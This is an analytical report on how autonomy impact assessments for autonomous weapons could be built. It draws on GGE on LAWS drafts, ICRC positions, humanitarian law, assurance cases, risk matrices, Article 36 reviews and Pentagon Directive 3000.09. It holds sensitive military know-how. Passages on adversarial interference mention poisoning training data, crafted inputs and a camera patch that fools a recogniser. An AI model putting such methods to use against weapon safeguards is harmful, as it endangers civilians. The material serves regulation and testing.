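# Autonomy impact assessments for weapons in complex environments: what they must establish and how reliable they can be

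## What is an autonomy impact assessment for a weapon?

An autonomy impact assessment is a written forecast of what a weapon's autonomous functions will do in use and what the consequences will be, with a judgement of how confident assessors can be in that forecast. It covers weapons that, once launched or switched on, find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Assessors would write it before an armed force fields the weapon, and revise it as the weapon, its software or the fighting around it changes.

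An autonomy impact assessment would predict what will happen if a force lets a particular weapon choose its own targets in a particular place, and state how sure anyone can be of that prediction. The assessment is a proposal, and no state or international body appears to run an official procedure under this name. It would draw on work that is already done. States carry out legal reviews of new weapons, test ranges produce evidence about how weapons behave, programme offices keep registers of risks, and safety engineers build assurance cases, which link claims about a system to the evidence for them.

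An assessment informs several decisions, made by different people at different times. When a defence ministry decides whether to develop a weapon, it has only a design and some experience with similar weapons, so the assessment is mostly a forecast. By the time the ministry decides whether to field the weapon, it should have test results. A commander then decides whether to use it in a given operation, and someone has to apply the general findings to the specific place, time and local population. After an accident or a software update, the decision is whether to withdraw the weapon. A favourable assessment for one decision does not settle the next, because a weapon that is fit for use in the open sea, for example, may not be fit for use in a harbour.

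The name follows two older practices. Since 1970 the United States has required its federal agencies to set out the likely environmental effects of major actions, such as building a dam, before committing to them. Algorithmic impact assessment applies the same idea to software that helps make decisions about people. Canada's federal departments, for instance, fill in a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, and the resulting score determines how much review and human involvement the system needs. An autonomy impact assessment would likewise put the prediction before the commitment and leave a record that others can later check the prediction against.

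The resemblance to an impact assessment for a dam weakens on a battlefield, where an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises tanks will start hiding tanks and building decoys. The people most exposed to harm are often civilians on the other side of a front line, whom nobody can consult, and much of the evidence is secret. The builder of a dam also knows where it will stand, whereas weapons end up in places their designers never saw, so assessors who leave out the place of use can conclude very little about impact.

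### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have argued over the term for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft of 18 December 2025, characterises such a system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of these tasks. A weapon counts under the draft even if a person has set the target's parameters, or if its users aim only to destroy objects. A weapon that a crew programs to attack tanks is therefore autonomous, because it selects which tank to attack.

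The group dropped the verb "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it that December, as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). In his account, people always do part of the identifying and selecting, even with a fully autonomous weapon. They choose the category of target, build the profile that the weapon will match against what it senses, and set how confident a match must be. They leave the last step to the weapon, which is determining whether a particular object fits the profile.

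Negotiators have since revised the wording. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a later text in early September 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the September agreement, the group's chair explains that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that test, a weapon with an autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon system even if its crews usually leave the mode off, and an assessment would have to cover that mode.

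The chair also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If planners name a class of targets and the system determines what to attack within it, the weapon falls within the characterisation. He recorded it as something different when planners pick out a specific group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. The difference can be small, as with the Army Tactical Missile System, an older American missile. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), it was designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of targets that human operators had selected. Each submunition could then search for and attack an armoured vehicle by itself.

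Weapons that choose among targets are not new. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Air defence systems are a familiar example. In their autonomous modes, they detect incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft and fire at them while an operator watches and can intervene. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, fly over an area until they find something to strike, and some have autonomous modes for attacking radars.

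In 2019 the ICRC described almost all such weapons as supervised by a person in real time, directed at objects, and active for short periods in places with few civilians, such as the sea or the area around a military base. That description is old and may no longer hold, but it explains why armed forces managed for decades without a special assessment of autonomy. They had kept the weapons in settings with few opportunities for error.

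A weapon can also be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Conn (2025) lists navigation, obstacle avoidance and target identification among the capabilities that can run autonomously, and notes that many factors affect the impact of each. A drone that flies itself to a point where its operator picks the target has autonomous navigation, but it is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here.

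### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some people class even landmines as autonomous weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a more useful example. According to the Lieber Institute article, a crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. Nobody approves the strike, but people compiled the library, and an engineer can list from it every signal that would trigger an attack.

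In one mode, the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, compares what its camera-like seeker picks up with characteristics of target types that it learned before the strike. To build a typical learned image recogniser, engineers use a training procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on many pictures. No one writes down the resulting rule. In Sari's analysis, the features the program relies on are proxies for the ones that matter in law. For example, an outline or texture may go with tanks in the training pictures without being what makes a tank a lawful target.

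For the Harpy, assessors have to find out what else in the area might emit a matching signal and what stands next to the radars. For a weapon with a learned recogniser, they have to answer the same kinds of questions about the area and also find out what the recogniser will treat as a target, since there is no list they can read.

AI can also be used in targeting without any autonomy in the weapon, through software that recommends targets to people. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish this software from autonomous weapons by how an error leads to harm. A false identification by decision-support software does harm only if a person acts on it, while one by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal strike. People may approve a bad recommendation, so human review doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, but an assessor of an autonomous weapon cannot count on that check at all.

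### Restricted and complex domains

How much assessors can foresee depends heavily on the setting. In a restricted domain, such as a board game or a simulator, the rules, inputs and possible actions are fixed and known. In a complex domain, nobody can list all the conditions beforehand, and other actors respond to the system. A Go opponent also responds, but only by placing a stone on one of 361 points or passing. An infantry company that has noticed a loitering munition can throw nets over its vehicles, light fires, drive into a village, or do something the designers didn't anticipate.

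Real settings lie between the extremes. A ship's defences, firing at fast objects over open water, operate in conditions closer to a restricted domain than a munition searching for vehicles among farms does. According to the ICRC, most existing autonomous weapons carry out specific tasks in highly constrained surroundings, which makes them relatively predictable. Blanchard and Bruun describe the international debate as mainly about advances in AI that would let weapons operate in open and changing surroundings and target individual people.

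According to the ICRC, a weapon's predictability depends on its environment, how it interacts with that environment, and the complexity of its task, as well as its design, so a machine that behaves predictably in one place may stop doing so in another. Assessors therefore have to judge the weapon for a particular task in a particular setting.

### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions, from predictability, which is how well someone can say beforehand what the system will do in particular circumstances. It uses predictability in a narrow sense, to mean knowing the process the system uses to carry out its task, and in a broad sense, to mean knowing the outcome of using the system.

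The anti-personnel landmine shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose a mine detonates 999 times out of 1,000 when something heavier than its set weight presses on it. It is very reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because anyone can explain what sets it off. In the broad sense, though, it is very unpredictable, because the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow will step on it, or in which year. The ICRC links the 1997 treaty ban to the harm this unpredictability did to civilians. A radar-seeking loitering munition has the same problem to a lesser degree. It may find and hit a matching radar every time, but its user cannot tell which radar it will hit, where, when, or who will be nearby.

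Conversely, a weapon may do just what its users expect when it works, but often fail to work. A high score in reliability trials therefore meets only part of an assessment's purpose. The ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense to some degree, because its surroundings trigger it, and that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. Even with unpredictability in the broad sense, users can sometimes foresee whether a strike will endanger civilians. They may not know which radar a munition will strike, for example, but still know that no civilians live near any radar in the area. The ICRC accepts that limits on task, area and time make the consequences easier to foresee. Evidence is needed in each case to establish how much these limits help.

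### Three rules of humanitarian law

Foresight matters legally as well as militarily. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules on which any judgement of a weapon's impact has to bear:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless they are directly taking part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
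- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

The GGE on LAWS affirmed in its December 2025 draft that these duties fall on people and states, not on machines. The draft would also prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more permissive, arguing that distinction limits how, when and where forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is right, general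 verdicts on the technology are of little use, and somebody has to work out how, when and where each weapon may be used.

Lawyers disagree about when the legal judgement must be made. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC's recent position is that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify yet at activation, so the machine must do some of the verifying afterwards. The dispute matters a good deal for how a treaty should be worded, but on either view the lawfulness of the attack depends on a forecast made before launch. Sari would allow a force to delegate a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and can account afterwards for how it did.

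### A munition searching for armoured vehicles

An invented example shows how these terms fit together. A loitering munition carries one warhead, so it can attack at most once. Its crew marks out an area of 20 square kilometres and launches the munition to search it for armoured vehicles for an hour. A learned image recogniser classifies objects in the view of the munition's downward-facing camera. When it classifies an object as an armoured vehicle with enough confidence, the munition attacks without anyone confirming the target first.

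The crew has named a class of targets and left the munition to choose among them, so this is an autonomous weapon system under both the chair's explanation and the December draft. The munition has more freedom than the American missile's submunitions, because that missile's operators had already chosen the group of targets below, while this crew has chosen an area and a length of time.

Reliability here includes how often the munition stays in the air for the hour and hits what it aims at. Predictability in the narrow sense concerns which image features make the recogniser report an armoured vehicle. In the broad sense, it concerns which object the munition will strike that afternoon and who will be standing beside it. The 20 square kilometres may hold tanks, tractors, ambulances and burnt-out wrecks, or no tanks at all, and the crew may not know which at launch.

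## What would such an assessment have to establish?

Before a force fields the munition that searches for armoured vehicles, somebody has to convince a minister, a legal adviser and a commander that it is fit to use. Many engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants handle a similar task by writing an assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes an engineering standard's definition of such a case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". An autonomy impact assessment also has to be specific to a particular job in a particular setting.

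### Claims, evidence and argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "over farmland in summer daylight, the munition attacks a tractor on fewer than one flight in 10,000". Evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as a trial flight or a measurement. The argument is the reasoning linking the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Writers of assurance cases split a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support.

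Suppose the developer flew the munition over 400 tractors on a test range and it attacked none of them. To support the claim about farmland with this result, the argument must add that the tractors on the range resemble the ones in the area, that the camera saw them from the same height and in similar light, and that nobody had trained the recogniser on those same tractors. If any of this is false, the test proves little about the farmland. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt that an argument holds. Assessors who write down the defeaters they know of make it much easier for others to check their work.

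The Pentagon's AI office has proposed a single top-level claim for every such case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that, throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope without introducing unacceptable risks. They chose "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk. They also explain why separate specialist reviews are not enough. A security team may check a robot for ordinary software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve it without discovering that a specially patterned patch in front of the camera can make the robot move dangerously.

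Older safety cases could rely heavily on design documents because engineers built the system to a specification and the same input always gave the same output. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of modern AI discover what a system can do only after training it. They write mainly about generative AI, and a munition's image recogniser does far less than a chatbot. But the recogniser's makers also learn how it behaves by testing it, so more of the safety case has to rest on statistics.

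### Seven claims

No standard prescribes what claims an autonomy impact assessment should contain. The ways in which an autonomous weapon can go wrong suggest at least these seven:

1. The stated operating envelope matches the conditions in which the weapon works.
2. Inside the envelope, wrongful engagements are rare enough.
3. At the edge of the envelope and beyond it, the weapon behaves tolerably.
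4. An adversary cannot easily make the weapon fail.
5. Users can foresee the weapon's effects and stop them.
6. The weapon is safe alongside other systems.
7. The other claims stay true after changes to the weapon or its surroundings.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions (place, time, targets, weather, opponents) in which the maker claims that the weapon works. To support this claim, assessors need measurements of how the sensor and recogniser perform as each condition varies, and a survey of what the area contains. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it as an indiscriminate attack. Assessors therefore have to find out how the munition responds to combine harvesters, bulldozers and burnt-out wrecks. The crew also have to be able to tell whether conditions on the day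 fall within the envelope, so a limit such as "few civilians nearby" is useful only if someone can count the civilians.

Whether wrongful engagements are rare depends on what the assessors count. Suppose the munition's recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one once in 1,000 looks and recognises a real tank 95% of the time. The munition searches an area with 300 civilian vehicles, looks once at each object in random order, and attacks the first match. If the area also contains two tanks, the chance that the munition hits a civilian vehicle is about 10%. If the tanks have left, the chance is about 26%. These figures are invented and assume that each look is independent, but they show why assessors need the error rate per flight, in areas with and without real targets, as well as the rate per object.

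An attack can also be wrongful when the munition identifies its target correctly. It may recognise a tank whose crew is surrendering, or one parked beside a queue of refugees. Trials that score only correct recognition would count both attacks as successes, so the evidence has to include judgements by people who know the law on whether each simulated attack would have been lawful.

Sooner or later, a force will use the weapon outside its envelope, by mistake or because the weather changes, so assessors need to know whether the weapon detects this and what it does next. A munition that ditches itself in a field when it meets fog is less dangerous than one that keeps attacking with a recogniser that no longer works. The evidence has to come from trials that deliberately exceed the weapon's limits. Kapusta and colleagues call AI algorithms "surprisingly brittle", so assessors should not assume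 that performance declines gradually at those limits.

An assessment needs separate evidence of how the weapon performs under enemy interference, because a good record in ordinary trials does not show that it can withstand someone trying to cause errors. Kapusta and colleagues list two main routes an enemy could take, which are corrupting the training data and presenting the finished system with inputs crafted to fool it. The natural test is to give a hostile team the weapon, time and money, and record how much of each they need to make it fail. The team should try to make it attack the wrong target as well as miss the right one, because an enemy might want the munition to hit something like a civilian bus.

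The ICRC expects users to allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. Assessors could test this foresight by asking trained crews before each trial flight what the munition might strike and where, then comparing their answers with what it did. To show that users can stop an attack, assessors need to time both the attack and the operator's response. If the munition dives for six seconds and an operator needs eight to notice the error and send a command, the command comes too late. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may act where communications are cut, or faster than a commander can intervene. For weapons that users cannot supervise and switch off, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, with a backup.

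Tests of a single munition can also miss dangers that arise when several systems work near each other. One munition might set a tank on fire, and a second, searching the next area, might detect the hot tank and attack it again after medics have reached it. The assessment therefore needs evidence from trials with the other systems present, including those of allies. This evidence is hardest to obtain for swarms, in which many machines coordinate and the group can behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from the design of one machine.

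The claim about changes matters because every other result applies only to the version of the weapon that was assessed. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told the states meeting in Geneva that each software fix can alter a system's behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal. Assessors therefore need a record of the version that produced each result and a list, agreed in advance, of the changes that would invalidate the results.

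### A check against 565 questions

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) contains a much longer list of 565 "risk elements", which is useful for finding gaps in a short one. The researchers, who worked at CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy, extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and from material on civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They removed duplicates and kept only the legal or ethical concerns that autonomy introduced and that someone could measure, test or otherwise act on. They worded the risk elements as questions so that buyers could turn them into contract requirements and commanders could use them as a checklist.

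The team sorted the questions into 13 areas, grouping those that seemed related, and asked Pentagon specialists to comment. The areas are common terminology, continuous legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, the necessity of autonomy, command and control, protected persons and objects, audit logs before operations, audit logs during operations, human-machine teaming, the adequacy of testing, training, mission length and area, and civil and natural rights. The last area covers uses other than lethal weapons.

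Most of the seven claims have a counterpart among these 13 areas. One area missing from the seven claims is the necessity of autonomy, meaning whether autonomy brings enough military advantage, or reduces civilian harm enough, to justify the added risk. This question should probably come before all seven. If a guided missile with a person choosing the target would do the job equally well, there is little reason to accept even a small risk from the munition. Enemy deception is one of the seven claims but has no area of its own among the 13, although it is one of the main differences between a weapon and a self-driving car.

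Stumborg and colleagues did not rank the questions, because a question's importance depends on the operation. They also warn against judging importance by how often a concern comes up. For example, the ability to recognise an act of surrender appeared in only two of the documents they reviewed. Their caution is sensible, but without a ranking, the list cannot be used to reach a verdict, because a weapon could fail only one question out of 565 and still be unsuitable for the operation.

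### How the claims combine into risk

To reach a verdict, assessors have to combine the claims into a judgement of risk. The usual starting point, which Wallach also uses, is to multiply the probability of a bad event by its consequences. With several possible events, the expected harm of one use is the sum

$$R = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n$$

where $p$ is the probability of each event and $s$ its severity. Severity depends heavily on the payload: Wallach compares an autonomous machine gun with an autonomous system that can launch a ballistic missile. A force also has to multiply by the number of uses. An accident that happens once in 10,000 flights is a remote possibility for a crew with one munition, but a force that launches 20,000 of them should expect two.

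The sum can mislead, because very different weapons can have the same average. One munition might kill one civilian on one flight in 100, while another, with a much larger warhead, kills 100 civilians on one flight in 10,000. Both kill an average of 0.01 civilians per flight. In 500 trial flights, the small munition would make about five fatal errors, which its makers could study and perhaps correct. The large one would have a 95% chance of making none, in which case the problem would first appear in combat, when the munition killed 100 civilians.

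Shared software makes this worse. Every munition of one type carries the same recogniser and therefore the same flaws, whereas soldiers make different mistakes on different days. If an enemy finds a way to fool the recogniser, the probability of failure can go from one in 10,000 to near certainty within a week. Assessors therefore have to report the worst plausible events separately from the average and state what could make many weapons fail at once.

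Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offer a fuller method, adapted from the one that the UN's climate panel uses. They break risk into four parts:

- Hazard is whatever could do the harm, such as the recogniser's errors, the payload, and the range and duration of the flight.
- Exposure is the people and things within reach of it.
- Vulnerability is what makes them easier to hurt. Civilians may be unable to leave, for instance, or may depend on medical devices that an attack could disrupt.
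- Response is whatever reduces the risk, including geographical limits programmed into the weapon, remote deactivation and outside audits.

The parts affect one another. For example, jamming that cuts the link to the munition both adds a hazard and removes a response.

The assessors then place each event in a matrix according to its severity and likelihood. The authors give this one as an illustration:

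| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

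The matrix would be far too coarse for weapons as it stands, because almost all the important distinctions lie within its first column. An event with a 15% chance of serious harm falls into the same box, labelled "negligible", as one with a one-in-a-million chance. Users would also have to decide whether the likelihood is per flight, per year or per war. The paper presents the matrix as an initial framework and mentions continuous scales as one way to refine it.

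Blanchard and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty is more useful. They ask assessors to rate the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, and to adjust the probability accordingly. For example, if assessors put mistaken targeting in the lowest likelihood band based on weak knowledge, they might have to treat it like a well-understood event in the next band up. An estimate of "one in 10,000" may come from 50,000 varied trial flights or from three engineers' guess, and a commander should not treat the two alike. The rule also gives developers a reason to gather evidence, since better knowledge can lower the rated risk even if the weapon stays the same.

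The last step is to decide how much risk to accept, which the authors call risk appetite. They suggest weighing the damage that a weapon does to a legal or moral principle against the importance of the military interest it serves. In their formula, the weight of the principle relative to the interest is

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

where $I_x$ is how far the weapon interferes with the principle, $C_y$ is how important the military interest is in the case at hand, and $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the values that the community gives to the two in the abstract. A high result calls for protecting the principle. The authors decline to fill in any numbers, because there is no agreement on them and any choice could look arbitrary.

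This kind of weighing suits proportionality but fits distinction less well, since no military advantage can justify directing an attack at civilians. The formula also depends on whose values go into it, and the people living in the 20 square kilometres under the munition would surely accept less risk than the army that launches it. The paper proposes that an international forum decide, but concedes that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community.

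### Would predictability be the right standard?

The words "rare enough", "tolerably" and "easily" in the seven claims leave room for disagreement about how strict the standard should be. The ICRC requires a weapon to be predictable before anyone weighs its benefits. It does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, but it would ban unpredictable ones and those that target people. It considers a weapon unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain how it functions and what effects it will have. In its legal analysis, using such a weapon amounts to "blind firing", because a user who cannot anticipate the effects cannot direct them at a military objective or limit them.

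To make prediction easier, the ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, so its status can change between launch and strike, whereas a tank's status is much more stable. Earlier versions of the Geneva text contained this restriction, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it. The invented munition would formally satisfy the restriction because it searches for armoured vehicles, but it could still be too unpredictable if nobody can say which tractors it will mistake for them.

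One objection is that predictability has no natural cut-off. Wallach holds that only laws of physics are absolutely predictable and that everything else is predictable to a degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a spectrum, and add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if it could do only negligible harm. SIPRI (2023) found that states and experts still disagreed about whether unpredictability can be a ground for prohibition, partly because it depends on the context.

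But someone who accepts that predictability comes in degrees can still support strict rules. Wallach himself wants a broad prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions. He would let the tolerable degree of unpredictability depend on the munition, rule out autonomous ballistic missiles and nuclear-armed submarines, and keep systems that rewrite their own programming off the battlefield. The ICRC can also reply that the word "sufficiently" in its proposal already sets a threshold. The law of war already requires commanders to judge whether civilian harm is "excessive", which has no natural cut-off either.

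A harder question is whether knowing the probabilities of a weapon's effects counts as being able to predict them. Taken literally, the ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful would rule out every recogniser trained by machine learning, since none has an error rate of zero. Human gunners make errors too. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks only that a user be "reasonably satisfied", which leaves room for small risks. But it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm that uses machine learning if they knew only probabilities.

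An artillery officer also knows only probabilities, and armies use artillery lawfully. But the officer chooses the aim point, and the shells scatter around it in a pattern that gunners have measured many times, whereas the odds for the swarm depend on what it meets, which nobody knows at launch. So probabilities can be enough if assessors know what they depend on and can check those conditions before each use. An assessment can apply this test, though it is demanding.

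### The case for judging by outcomes

Kate Conroy, who formerly published as Kate Devitt, has a different objection. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), written for an ICRC conference, she argues that focusing on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". She thinks the threshold for sufficient predictability is probably subjective and will vary with an armed force's objectives. More importantly, she says that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars was meticulously planned and carried out by people, with the AI playing a limited role and doing exactly what they asked. A perfectly predictable weapon can therefore still kill many civilians if its users want that or are willing to accept it.

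Other work on civilian harm supports the emphasis on institutions. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who traces much unintended civilian harm to rules of engagement, tactics and choices of weapon, whose effects an army could have foreseen. AI used in targeting would carry those choices forward and amplify them. Conn argues that lawmakers who concentrate on lethal autonomous weapons may overlook other systems that cause many civilian deaths.

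The best reply to Conroy is that predictability may still be necessary even though, as she shows, it is insufficient. A commander who wants to spare civilians cannot do so with a weapon whose effects are unknown. Assessors can also judge predictability before anyone dies, whereas outcomes become known only afterwards. Conroy accepts part of this. She warns that machine-learning systems can be very unreliable, and says that people must be able to vouch for how a weapon behaves once they can no longer intervene. Her objection matters most for what else an assessment should include. She calls for tests based on the law, better information about the civilians in an area, and impact assessments for the intended operation. An assessor who followed her advice would examine the orders and target lists as well as the munition.

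Some people would go further and judge autonomous weapons against soldiers or existing arms. Soldiers panic, tire and take revenge. If an autonomous weapon would achieve the same military result with half the civilian deaths, then banning it because nobody can explain how it recognises targets would lead to more civilian deaths. Blanchard and colleagues count this among the risks of regulation, since excessive rules could prevent uses that improve compliance with the law. Conroy agrees that autonomous weapons could comply better than people, but only if armed forces invest in compliance, and she sees little interest in that so far.

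According to the ICRC's legal analysis, the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so if a force could feasibly use another weapon that would reduce civilian harm by allowing a person to intervene before the strike, the law may require it to do so. On this view, the fair comparison is with the best alternative available to the force that day, because the average soldier is too low a standard. Outperforming a frightened conscript with a rifle does not justify using the munition if the same unit also has guided missiles whose operators can see the target and abort.

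### What a comparison with humans would need

Assessors would need baseline data on whichever alternative they compare the weapon with. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often defend AI systems by claiming they are no worse than what they replace, even though nobody formally certified the older system. The gaps in baseline data would be larger in war.

Assessors need to know how often soldiers decided not to fire. They can get the number of errors from reports of civilian deaths, but to calculate an error rate they also need the number of times soldiers saw a possible target and had to decide whether to fire. They need the true status of each target, which armies often cannot establish after a strike, and a count of harm that does not rely only on the attacker's own reports. They also need to know what the soldiers achieved militarily, because a weapon that never fired would cause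 no harm but would have no military effect either.

The form of human involvement affects the baseline too. An appendix to *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) considers a case where an operator and a machine each judge whether a target is protected, and either can block the attack. If the target is protected, protection fails in only one of the four combinations of judgements, when both are wrong. Without the operator, it fails in two of the four, because the machine's error is then enough. The drawback of having both is that attacks on lawful targets are blocked in three of the four combinations. A comparison between a machine alone and a soldier alone would leave out this pairing, which may be the safest of the three.

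The assessment must also compare autonomous weapons and soldiers under similar conditions. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, so the weapons' record would look better than that of infantry in a city even if they were worse at distinguishing civilians from combatants. Autonomous weapons may also change how many attacks a force makes. If soldiers make two wrongful attacks in every 100 and a cheap munition makes one, the munition has half the error rate. But a force that launches 400 munitions where it would once have made 100 attacks will make four wrongful attacks instead of two.

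Without such data, the claim that a weapon is safer than a soldier is a hypothesis, and assessors should label it as one. They can still ask whether users can foresee and limit the weapon's effects in the intended setting, and whether the force has a less harmful way to do the same job. Some of the missing data would be fairly cheap to collect. A force could put human crews and the munition through the same trials, with the same mix of tanks and tractors, and record every decision, including decisions not to fire.

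## What do existing weapons reviews require?

Armed forces already review new weapons before using them, so some of the evidence for the seven claims should exist before an autonomy impact assessment begins. How much depends on the country. Most states have a treaty duty to check that a new weapon is lawful. The United States and Britain have added internal rules on autonomy and AI, and states meeting in Geneva have spent three years negotiating common wording that is not yet binding. None of these sets a maximum rate of wrongful engagements.

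### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually check first whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then consider whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a particular military target or keep its effects within lawful limits.

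The hypothetical munition that searches for armoured vehicles would probably pass if the reviewers had a desert in mind, where almost everything that moves is military. Because of the word "some", they could approve it for the desert and forbid it over farmland. By the usual reading, however, a state has to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If the army has described the munition as a desert weapon, the review may not address the tractors it could encounter over farmland.

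Article 36 does not specify what evidence a state must gather. A lawyer can review a rifle with only its specifications, some test firings and medical data on the wounds, because a soldier will decide what to shoot at and that decision is judged separately under the law. With the munition, the recogniser does part of the target selection, so the lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The lawyer also needs to understand enough statistics to tell whether the trials support the developer's stated error rate.

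Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders rarely know how thorough a review was. Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons effectively. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. The United States is not a party but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

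### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

That policy includes Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each strike. Commanders and operators can also exercise judgement when they decide where to launch the weapon, how long it will operate and what it may attack.

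Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Lawyers review the weapon at both points. Approving the weapon twice fits the way evidence accumulates, since the officials see a design and a test plan the first time and should see test results the second.

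The directive is more specific about evidence than Article 36. Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. For the munition, a suitable trial would include an opposing team that parks tanks in barns, builds decoys and tries again after seeing what worked. This would produce evidence for several of the seven claims, especially the one about enemy interference.

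After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. If the changed weapon differs substantially from the approved one, the senior officials must review it again. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that the directive does not define a "substantial" update or state how often a force should re-examine a model it keeps retraining. They also cite critics, some in the defence industry, who warn that weapons with AI may enter service without a rigorous review.

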